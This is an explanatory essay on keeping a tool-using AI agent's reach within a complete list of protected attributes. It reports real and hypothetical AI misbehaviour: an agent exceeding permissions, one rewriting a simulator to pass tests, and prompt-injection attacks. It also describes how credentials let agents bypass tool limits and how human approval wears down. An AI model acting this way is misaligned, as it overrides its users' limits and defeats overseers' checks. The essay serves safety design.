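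An agent with the payment account's credentials can also bypass earlier restrictions. The £50 cap and the rule that an order must be cancelled before a refund were part of the refund tool's code, and the agent can send requests to the payment company without using that tool. The monthly budget of £2,000 still applies only if the payment company enforces it. Otherwise, the agent can take the entire bank balance.

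The credentials matter as much as the command line. On an isolated computer with no network connection and no logins, a command line could change none of the twelve attributes directly. In September 2026, Takashita (*Reachability, Not Observation*, 2026) asked a commercial coding agent to list its tools in one session and sort them into ten classes of effect. The agent could see 43 of its 143 tools at the start and the other 100 after a search. The first 43 already covered all ten classes, so the other 100 added convenience but no new kind of effect.

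The command line alone reached five of the ten classes: writing files, starting programs, using the network, changing the code repository and reading secrets. Takashita worked out that if someone removed every other tool with effects in any of the ten classes, those five would still be possible through the command line. The other five, which included messaging people and publishing, would become unreachable, but only because the command line had no credentials for them. The shop's agent would have such credentials, so removing its message tool would not stop it from sending messages.

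Takashita describes the evidence as narrow. It comes from one session, and the agent classified the tools from their descriptions. The software around the agent may also block individual calls. The inventory did not account for this, so it measures what the tools could do if every call went through.

An agent with access to a command line can affect things far outside its task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three incidents inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. In the third, Claude tried to stop programs across about two thousand groups and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds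 of processors. An automated check blocked all three. Someone writing an effect table for "upload the report" would probably have listed only the internal drive.

If the shop keeps the command line and inspects each command for danger, it faces a general limit proved in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026). The proof takes a program that people consider dangerous and counts every program that computes the same thing as equally dangerous, however it is written. No algorithm can always recognise such programs, or always predict whether an agent with a general computing device will run one. If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, an algorithm can make that prediction, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for such problems can take impractically long on large cases.

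Like the earlier argument from the halting problem, the theorem concerns what the agent will run, so the shop can still list everything the login can touch in the command line's row. But the theorem rules out shortening that row by relying on a perfect filter for commands.

### More time, homemade tools and helpers

Longer work does not enlarge the closure, because the closure already allows any number of calls. It matters for attributes the owner removed because their changes seemed too small or too slow, like the fourth quantity in the earlier example, which could change by at most 0.01(T − 3), a limit that grows with T.

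For example, the shop dropped the rule that overworked staff can make mistakes in delivery addresses, prices and other customers' records. With ten extra phone calls a day and one mistake per 5,000 calls, the total reaches the shop's threshold of 0.1 expected mistakes on day 50. If the shop likes the trial and leaves the agent running past that day, the reach grows from seven attributes to ten without any change to the agent.

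An agent with a command line can also write a small program, save it and reuse it. Under the agent's login, the program can do only what that login allows, so a correct row for the command line already covers it. But the program may keep running after the agent has stopped, so a limit on the agent's working time won't necessarily stop it. A colleague may also find the program useful and run it from an account with more rights. The colleague would then be unintentionally helping the agent change things that its own login does not let it change.

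Similarly, when an agent starts other agents with the same tools and credentials, these helpers add no new attribute to the closure, as Takashita points out, but they do increase the amount of change. Ten helpers that each cause ten extra phone calls a day would bring the shop to its threshold of 0.1 mistakes in five days instead of fifty. If a helper has a login that the first agent lacks, the closure grows too, and the owner has to include everything that login can change.

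### Which tools developers publish and download

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) measures how quickly the supply of tools is changing. It covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to an agent. One server might search for concert tickets, while another might let the agent control a whole browser.

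Stein searched the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and found 73,338 possible servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked which were genuine. After this and other filters, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools into three types: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. It also labelled each server as narrow if it gives access to a limited environment, such as one company's service, or general-purpose if it gives access to an unrestricted one, such as the web.

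Fourteen people checked samples of 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of the labels for perception, reasoning and action. Six people checked the labels for generality and agreed with 72%, so figures about general-purpose tools are less certain.

To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads from two public software registries. These data cover 3,854 of the servers, which offer 42,498 tools.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
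|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers written with AI assistance | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

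Over the whole period, general tools, which work in unrestricted environments, made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of downloads. Of general-purpose server downloads, 94% were of servers that could act. By contrast, 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in limited environments. Stein concludes that agents may be taking their most consequential actions where people have the least control.

Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Among high-stakes jobs, finance had far more action tools than the overall pattern would predict. In other high-stakes jobs, tools usually supported the less risky parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

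Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its public history contained a trace of a coding agent, such as a note naming the agent as co-author, so the count misses assistance that left no trace. The count also doesn't show that agents are extending their own reach, because in most cases a person presumably asked for the tool and decided to publish it. The rise in AI assistance from 6% to 62% does show that writing a new tool takes much less human effort than it did, which removes one of the limits that kept tool sets small. Stein notes that monitoring published tools will stop working if agents start to write tools whenever they need them, since nobody would publish those.

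Download counts don't measure how often agents call a tool. A developer may download a server, try it once and forget it, while an agent may call another tool thousands of times after a single download. The counts also leave out servers that run on someone else's computer and copies that companies keep internally. Stein also had to treat each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. The figures may therefore mostly show what developers are trying out.

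The difference between downloads and calls matters less for studying an agent's reach than for studying its behaviour, because an installed tool belongs in the effect table even if the agent never calls it. A larger problem is that download counts don't reflect credentials, so a browser signed in to a bank counts the same as one with no saved logins.

Many agents still appear to be tightly limited. Narrow tools make up 85.7% of Stein's collection, and the general-purpose share of published servers has stayed at about 21%. Stein also cites *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners, which found that 68% of deployers restrict their agents, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

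An agent may be able to reach a lot in ten steps. The refund agent can reach all seven of its attributes with three calls, one to each tool, and a single shell command can start a program that changes a thousand records. Limiting steps restricts reach only when each step can do little. The survey is therefore reassuring about agents with narrow tools, but much less so about the general-purpose servers that make up nearly half of Stein's downloads.

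### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the median stretch of unaided work stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The 99.9th percentile matters more for working out an agent's reach, because reach depends on the longest sequence of actions the agent may take.

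The increase was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that better models are not the only cause, and that people may be giving the agent longer tasks or interrupting it less.

Another common measure is the length of task a model can complete, given as the time a human expert would need. METR, which tests AI models, published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgement.

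In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic warns that METR's figures measure how hard a task is by the time a person would take, not how long the model runs. The figures therefore do not show that agents run unattended for a week. METR also tests models without human interruptions or real consequences. A model might finish a week's work in an hour, so a limit on working time may restrict it less than the owner expects.

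Results from inside companies are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The share varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

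Naam's argument is reassuring for people who worry about how soon agents will replace researchers, but less so for someone relying on a list of protected attributes, because an agent that fails a four-hour task may still have worked on it for a long time and changed many things. Success figures understate how much unattended work people allow.

### How often people approve what agents do

Risky actions that a person has to approve first still belong in the reach. The closure includes them because the person may well click "approve". Data on what people approve support this caution.

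In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

Many users also let the agent act without asking permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands. Anthropic puts the share that allows any command at 5%. Another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which has much the same effect. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

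Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the drop suggests that human approval may become less reliable over hours of work.

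Anthropic now uses an automated classifier as the default reviewer on several plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. Anthropic sells the product and so has an interest in this result, though some of the supporting tests came from outside firms.

A classifier that blocks most dangerous commands makes harm less frequent but doesn't reduce what the agent can affect. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, but if an agent tried three dangerous commands and the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each, at least one would get through about 30% of the time. The owner therefore still has to list everything such a command could change.

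### Agents connected to personal accounts

Coding agents mostly work for people with some technical knowledge. Since September 2026, large companies have also been selling general assistants to consumers. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers who pay $20 a month, having first limited them to a $100 plan. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things without being asked, depending on which accounts the user connects. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) notes that Dots and Meta's rival assistant, Muse, can use their owners' emails, logins and calendars.

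Here the user sets the agent's reach by connecting accounts, usually without thinking of it that way. Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta's Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026) reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. That makes about eight million possible pairs, too many for any user to check, and any pair might combine in a way that neither app's makers considered. Reading a calendar or a contact list is harmless on its own, but an agent that can read both and send email can tell a contact when the user's house will be empty, and that contact might pass it on to a burglar.

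The companies do restrict these agents. When a Dot does background research on its own initiative, it has read-only access to the connected apps, and users keep control of sensitive tasks such as changing passwords. According to Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse* (2026), Muse needs approval before it publishes, sends or spends anything. These limits are useful, especially read-only access, which the connected service can enforce. Approval depends on the person giving it paying attention. Dots can also pass tasks to other agents, so users need to know whether the same limits apply to those agents.

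### What agents do with finer control

A larger set of actions can add to the attributes an agent affects, or give it finer control over those it already affects. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this before language-model agents were common. They trained agents in four simulated settings: traffic, COVID response, a video game and insulin treatment. Each agent pursued one of nine flawed objectives, and the researchers also measured how well it met the objective the designers intended.

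In a traffic experiment, the agent controlled the acceleration of some of the cars. The researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, then made the step smaller. With finer steps, the agent scored about the same on its flawed objective but worse on the true one. The harm came from controlling the same cars more precisely, without gaining control over anything new.

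The researchers also gave agents larger neural networks without changing the actions available to them. In one traffic task, cars had to merge from a side road onto a highway. The objective was high average speed, but the designers wanted short journeys. Agents with small networks let the merging cars in, while those with larger networks learned to stop them on the side road. This kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the passengers of the stopped cars stuck. In four of the nine cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly like this once the network passed a certain size.

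The small agents could also have stopped the cars, but they never learned that doing so would raise their score. A protected list based on what these agents did would have looked sufficient and then failed with a bigger network, whereas one based on what they could affect would have included the waiting time of merging cars from the start.

Pan and colleagues found that the true objective fell in only five of the nine cases. In the video game, agents with larger networks scored better on both objectives. The experiment with finer steps used a single network size in one simulated setting, so it shows that more precise control can do harm but not how often it will.

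Newer tests vary what language-model agents may do without asking. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 attacks on several models, ten times each. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.0% of attempts when it had full access and 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. Attacks on Anthropic's recent models succeeded in 0.09% of attempts without extra safeguards and in none with them. Results therefore varied widely between models given the same freedom, much as Qu and colleagues found for one model in different products.

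None of these experiments added tools to a language-model agent one at a time and compared the damage with the agent's computed reach. Until one does, the claim that a larger reach leads to more harm rests on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, small simulations, and incidents in which agents used access they did not need. Stein cites agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which they could do only because they had tools for irreversible changes.

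### How soon the condition lapses

For a narrow agent in a fixed job, the condition can hold for months or years. The shop's original agent has one change known in advance, on day 50, when the dropped rule about overworked staff starts to matter. Other changes will come without warning. The payment company may add a feature to the agent's login, or a manager may start to base decisions on the agent's notes. A small shop might see a few such changes a year, though that is a guess. Each one is specific enough for somebody to notice and add to the table.

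A better model in the same job adds no row to the effect table, so a list that covers everything the tools can disturb stays complete. But if the shop left some attributes off the list because the agent could disturb them but not steer them, a model that predicts customers' reactions more accurately may be able to steer them. The better model may also be more capable of finding flaws in the software that enforces its limits.

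For a general assistant, the condition probably fails from the start. An agent with a browser and an email account can affect anything that the people who read what it writes might do, and nobody can list all of that. Even a table limited to direct changes would soon be out of date. The number of public tools grew 36-fold in the 13 months to February 2026, doubling about every two and a half months. If that pace continued, a table that covered every public tool would be missing half of them about two and a half months later. No single agent has all those tools, so its table would go out of date more slowly, but a user can connect another account in a minute, and working out what the agent can affect through it can take days.

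Many business agents will fall between these two. OpenAI is testing specialist Dots for customer support and invoices, with their own credentials and access to company systems. Such an agent could be as narrow as the refund agent or as general as a new employee. Its job title doesn't show which, so the owner has to check what its credentials allow. Slow drift is a smaller danger for this kind of agent than a single convenient decision, such as lending it a staff login for an afternoon because its tools couldn't handle one customer's request.

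## What to do when the list is no longer complete

A protected list is complete only for the tools, logins, running time, number of copies, model and surroundings that the owner assumed when checking it. If the owner writes these assumptions down next to the list, anyone who changes one of them can see that the list must be checked again.

### Events that should reopen the analysis

| Event | How it can make the list incomplete | What to check |
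|---|---|---|
| A new tool or credential | it adds actions, or supplies something an older tool needed | the closure |
| A longer run | small or slow changes add up | every attribute the owner dropped because it changed too little |
| More copies | their effects add up, and their tools may combine | one closure and one set of totals for all the copies |
| A stronger model | it may steer what it could only disturb before, or get past a barrier | attributes the owner left out because the agent could not steer them, and the software that enforces the limits |
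| A changed environment | a change in one attribute now affects others | the environment rules, and who reads the agent's output |

A short program can detect the first four. Before each day's work, it compares the agent's tools, logins, model version, number of copies and days in use with the owner's record, and blocks the agent from starting if they don't match. For the refund agent, the record would include an expiry date of day 50, because of the dropped rule about overworked staff.

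Changes in the environment are harder to catch because nobody has to tell the owner about them. The shop can read the notices its payment company sends and regularly ask staff what they now use the agent's notes for. It should also check again if its logs show an effect outside the closure, if it gives the agent a new objective, or if people start to care about something they used to ignore.

Regulators already ask for something similar on a larger scale. Developers who sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models must submit a safety report before releasing a model and update it as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice key takeaways*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, adds that they should assess the risks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they doubt that their safety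 framework is adequate. A yearly check alone would be too slow for the refund agent, whose list lapses after seven weeks.

A stronger model is also a reason to review the objective. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps in an objective, even without intending to deceive anyone.

If the check finds an attribute that the list doesn't cover, the quickest remedy is usually to undo the change or restrict what the new tool can do. If the owner needs the agent's new abilities, there are four other responses.

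| Response | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the list | an owner who can name every new attribute that matters | the agent can change more than anyone can list |
| Limit how hard the agent optimises | a harmless way of behaving to start from, and a well-chosen limit | a single bad action would be too many |
| Allow only listed changes | software that blocks all other changes | the work needs changes nobody can list in advance, or a listed change has unlisted effects |
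| Keep revising the objective | a slow, efficient agent and an attentive owner | the agent can do great damage between reviews |

### Extending the list

A longer list is enough when a change adds a few attributes that the owner can name, as the tool for changing delivery addresses did. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a longer list is enough for a very capable agent in a complex environment. It calculates how much a designer would have to tell such an agent about what people want before the agent could safely optimise without limits.

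In their model, the agent knows its environment and chooses whatever policy scores best on a proxy reward, which is the designer's imperfect version of the true reward. Both depend only on the outcome. The true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance:

- An agent may follow a policy that someone chose without knowing anything about the environment or what people want. A robot with an untrained network for a brain falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the best average true reward that such a policy can achieve.
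- A capable agent may optimise an objective that has nothing to do with what people want. It could rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. V̄ is the best average true reward that such an objective can achieve, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of that reward.

An average true reward below a threshold V† counts as catastrophic, where V† lies somewhere between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. By Theorem 1, an agent can avoid catastrophe only if its proxy reward contains at least

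(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

bits of information about the true reward. The divergence D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability a differs from one that does so with probability b. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in ten, the designer must supply at least 23 bits. With p at one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million.

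A special case shows why low attainability makes the objective harder to specify. Suppose each outcome is either good or bad, and a random outcome is good with probability V̄.

1. Deal the outcomes at random into L piles. Only one pile turns out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which, so p = 1/L.
2. The agent picks whichever outcome in the attainable pile has the highest proxy reward. To be safe, the proxy reward therefore has to put a good outcome on top in enough of the piles.
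3. Raising the chance of a good outcome on top of one pile from V̄ to V† takes at least D(V† ‖ V̄) bits.
4. Information about one pile reveals nothing about the others, so the L piles together take at least L times as many.

The theorem depends on two independence assumptions. First, knowing which outcomes the agent can attain must give no information about how good they are. Second, the true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution. The second assumption is far from realistic, because it implies that someone who learned how bad it is to lose 1,000 photographs could infer nothing about how bad it is to lose 1,001.

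Theorem 2 relaxes the second assumption by sorting similar outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. An agent attains a group by attaining any outcome in it, so the minimum can only stay the same or fall.

How much it helps to group similar outcomes depends on whether they are attainable in the same circumstances. Marklund and colleagues think they usually are, in which case grouping hardly helps. If a thousand outcomes were attainable independently, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, at least one of them would be attainable 63% of the time.

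Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. They agree that a designer can rule out any particular failure after identifying it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They suggest, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need to describe millions or billions of them.

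Neither theorem is about protected lists, so applying them to lists is an inference. A list is one way of telling an agent what people want, so a list for the kind of agent the theorems cover presumably needs at least as much information as any other safe objective would.

Attainability is low in these examples because the designer can't predict which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, not because the agent is restricted, so restricting an agent need not lengthen the list. The refund agent's owner knows that the agent can always leave everything on the list unchanged. If people find all the outcomes in which it does so about equally good, those outcomes form a group with an attainability near 1, and the minimum is only a few bits. This doesn't prove that a short list is enough for the refund agent, but the theorems give no reason to think it isn't.

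### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

A longer list doesn't help if the objective covers the right attributes but trades them off wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that rise with every attribute people care about. Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the feasible states are bounded. It shows that some objective of this kind drives utility down to a given level η or lower if and only if utility is that low in some feasible state where no attribute can rise unless another falls.

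In an example from Cross and colleagues, an agent that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. They prove that such objectives exist but don't show that training is likely to produce them.

They recommend designs that limit how hard an agent optimises, such as Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its actions instead of always taking the best one. Marklund and colleagues analyse a similar limit. Their limited agent starts from P₀, which gives equal probability to all the policies that do best on average for someone who knows nothing about the environment or people's preferences. It then shifts probability towards policies with a high expected proxy reward f(π):

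P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × e^(λf(π)).

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the objective, and as λ grows, it concentrates on the policies with the highest scores.

Their Theorem 3 shows that even a crude objective can help if the pressure is low enough. For any number of bits above zero, there is a proxy reward containing at most that much information, and a λ above zero, with which the agent does better on average than V₀. This holds whenever the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value. The proxy reward in the proof is a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise, so a slight push towards it helps on average.

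The gain may be tiny, and the theorem doesn't specify which λ to use. It guarantees only that some crude objective works, so another with the same amount of information might do harm under the slightest pressure.

Reducing the pressure doesn't reduce the agent's reach. Suppose P₀ contains 1,000 policies, one of which empties the shop's bank account and scores 10, while the others score 0. The agent picks the harmful policy with probability 0.1% when λ is 0, 0.27% when λ is 0.1, and 96% when λ is 1. The probability is never zero, so the bank balance stays within reach and the owner still has to protect it.

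Developers reduce optimization pressure by keeping a model close to an earlier version during training, or by stopping training early. A shop that rents a finished model can do neither, but it can choose a less capable model.

### Allowing only listed changes

A protected list forbids certain changes and allows the rest. An allow-list permits only the changes it names, so if the owner forgets an attribute, the agent can't change it.

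In the 2018 post *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout proposed an allow-list for agents that learn from rewards. The designer shows the agent examples of acceptable changes, such as videos of objects changing from one kind into another. The agent then receives a penalty for any other change in what it believes the objects around it are. In 100 simulated grid worlds, an ordinary agent broke over 80 vases on its way to a goal, while the agent with the allow-list broke none at reasonable levels of sensor noise.

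TurnTrout argues that an incomplete allow-list leads to missed opportunities but not unsafe behaviour. This holds only if the system can recognise the change. TurnTrout's own counterexample is an agent that passes strong magnets over a hard drive. The magnets erase the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so the agent receives no penalty.

A more serious objection is that the agent may obstruct other people. If the penalty applies to any unlisted change, whoever makes it, the agent has a reason to prevent such changes. The refund agent might stop customers from correcting their own addresses. TurnTrout warns that, in an extreme case, an agent might put everything into some kind of protective stasis before starting its task. TurnTrout calls such agents "clingy", and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls this incentive "interference".

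The reply is to penalise only effects the agent is responsible for. TurnTrout's follow-up, *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, describes how an agent could identify them. For each step of its plan, the agent simulates stopping just before the step and stopping just after it. It counts an effect as its own if the effect appears only in the second simulation and also occurs at the same time under the full plan. If the agent moves a vase and a person then decides to break it, the agent is not penalised for the breakage. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) also compares acting with not acting at each step, partly to allow for people's reactions.

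TurnTrout acknowledges that this solution lets the agent avoid penalties by getting people to make the changes it wants, because it isn't penalized for what people do. TurnTrout suspects that no simple rule can separate manipulation from ordinary influence without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. A commenter raised the problem of delayed effects, such as when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that later breaks it. TurnTrout answered that the simulations run long enough to include these effects, but this requires a very accurate model of the world.

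The objection is much weaker if software blocks the agent's own unlisted changes instead of penalising the agent for changes in the world. The refund agent is then not penalised when a customer corrects an address, so the allow-list gives it no reason to interfere. But software can block only the agent's direct changes, such as editing a price. It can't stop a customer from writing a bad review after reading a permitted message. The owner therefore still has to use the environment rules to trace the effects of each permitted change.

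An allow-list also rules out useful changes that nobody thought of. TurnTrout suggests the agent could propose additions, provided it has no stake in whether people approve them. Otherwise, it would have a reason to manipulate those people.

### Revising the objective as the work proceeds

An owner who can't write a complete objective may still know what matters most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an owner who can replace the objective, or switch off the agent, at regular intervals.

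This isn't enough, because an agent could gain a tiny amount ε of some attribute in the objective while destroying 1/ε of an omitted one. If an agent might do this, the owner's safest choice is to switch it off immediately (Proposition 3).

They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it changes nothing more than it has to. More exactly, it never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the objective, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less. An efficient agent may still sacrifice an omitted attribute, but only to score better on the objective.

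The sensitivity of an attribute is how much utility rises per unit of the shared resource when the attribute increases slightly:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

where U is utility and C is the constraint function. Suppose the objective has room for J attributes. By Theorem 3 of their paper, the owner should choose the J most sensitive ones and value them as people would if everything else kept its present value. As long as each is strictly more sensitive than every omitted attribute, there is a neighbourhood around the present state in which any efficient gain on the objective is also a gain in utility. Within it, a unit of the resource is worth more in any chosen attribute than in any omitted one.

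Proposition 4 adds a limit on the agent's speed. If the agent moves slower than ε and the owner reviews its work every δ units of time, it travels less than εδ between reviews. When every state within that distance lies in the neighbourhood, utility rises whenever the objective does. At each review, the owner recalculates the sensitivities and writes a new objective. This can continue until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

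In the earlier example, utility was √A + √B + √C + √D, the total could not exceed 20, and the start was (1, 5, 5, 5). A has a sensitivity of 0.5 and the others have 0.22 each, so an objective with room for one attribute should mention A. Suppose the agent adds one unit to A each hour. Because it is efficient, it uses the four spare units first. If the owner checks after four hours, all four attributes are equally sensitive, and the owner stops the agent at the maximum utility of 8.94. If the owner waits nine hours instead, A may be at 10 and D at zero, with utility at 7.63, slightly below where it started.

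If the agent also leaves unmentioned attributes alone, the owner can do better. In Proposition 5, the owner puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in each new objective, so the agent shifts resources from one to the other. Utility then converges to the highest possible value. For example, from a start of (1, 9, 3, 3), utility stopped at 8.70 with the fixed objective and list described earlier, but would reach 8.94 with this method.

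All these results assume smooth functions and no increasing returns, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the compactness condition from their Theorem 2. Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although optimising a proxy can also go wrong with those functions. The objection is weaker against the interactive results, because the proof of Theorem 3 doesn't use the condition.

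The practical demands are harder to meet. The owner has to know which attributes are most sensitive, because overlooking one can break the guarantee. The agent must be unable to stop the owner from changing the objective. Some actions also can't be done gradually, so an agent that can delete a database with one command can leave the safe neighbourhood before anyone can review its work.

### Choosing a response

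After any of the triggering events, the owner can proceed as follows:

1. Keep the old setup until the check is finished. If the change has already happened, pause the agent.
2. Update the effect table and the environment rules, compute the closure again, and recalculate every attribute dropped because it changed too little. If the list is still complete, record the new assumptions and let the agent continue.
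3. Otherwise, try to undo the change, narrow the tool, or alter the surroundings so that the attribute is out of reach again.
4. If that costs too much, and the owner can name every uncovered attribute, add them to the list and have something outside the agent enforce it.
5. If the owner can't name them all, use software to block every direct change that isn't on an allow-list. Then trace what the allowed changes can lead to.
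6. If the work needs changes that nobody can list in advance, let the agent make them on a copy or in small, reversible steps. Review each step and revise the objective before the next.
7. If the agent could still do serious, irreversible harm between reviews, don't give it the access.

The owner can also limit the optimisation pressure at any point, but not as a substitute for one of these steps.

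The program that checks the refund agent's assumptions stops the agent on day 50, because mistakes by overworked staff now let it affect three more attributes. The shop could stay below the threshold of 0.1 mistakes for a full year by sending fewer messages, but it would have to cut the extra phone calls from ten a day to under about 1.4, which might make the agent useless.

The shop could instead have a second employee check changes to the records. If this catches nine mistakes in ten, the expected number of uncaught mistakes falls from 0.73 to 0.07 a year, and the three attributes stay out of reach until day 500. The procedure then ends at step 3, and the shop sets a new expiry date. If it later adds the tool for changing delivery addresses, it will reach step 4 and add one entry to the list.

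The coding agent is a much harder case. Suppose the shop's developer wants it to maintain the website through a command line. With a staff login, the agent can reach all twelve attributes and many that nobody has listed, so the check fails at step 2. At step 3, the developer takes away the login and gives the agent a copy of the website's code on an isolated computer, with no customer data, passwords or network connection. Through the command line, the agent can now change only that computer.

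The developer still can't name everything that new code might do, so step 4 doesn't apply. At step 5, the operating system lets the agent edit the website's pages but not the tests, the deployment settings or the allow-list. The agent therefore can't pass its tests by rewriting them, the way the agent in the electricity example rewrote the simulator.

But the code will eventually run on the real website with the website's own permissions, so if the website can change prices, the agent's code can too. The developer therefore has to narrow the website's login as well, and count whatever that login can still change as within the agent's reach. For the rest, the developer relies on step 6, reviewing each change before it goes live and keeping changes small enough to read and easy to reverse. This is weaker protection than a complete list, because a harmful change that looks harmless may still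 get through.

If the website fails one night, the quickest repair may be to lend the agent the staff login. Under step 7, the developer should refuse, because one wrong command could delete the orders and their backups. The agent can instead suggest commands for the developer to read and run, though this will take longer and the shop will be losing sales in the meantime.
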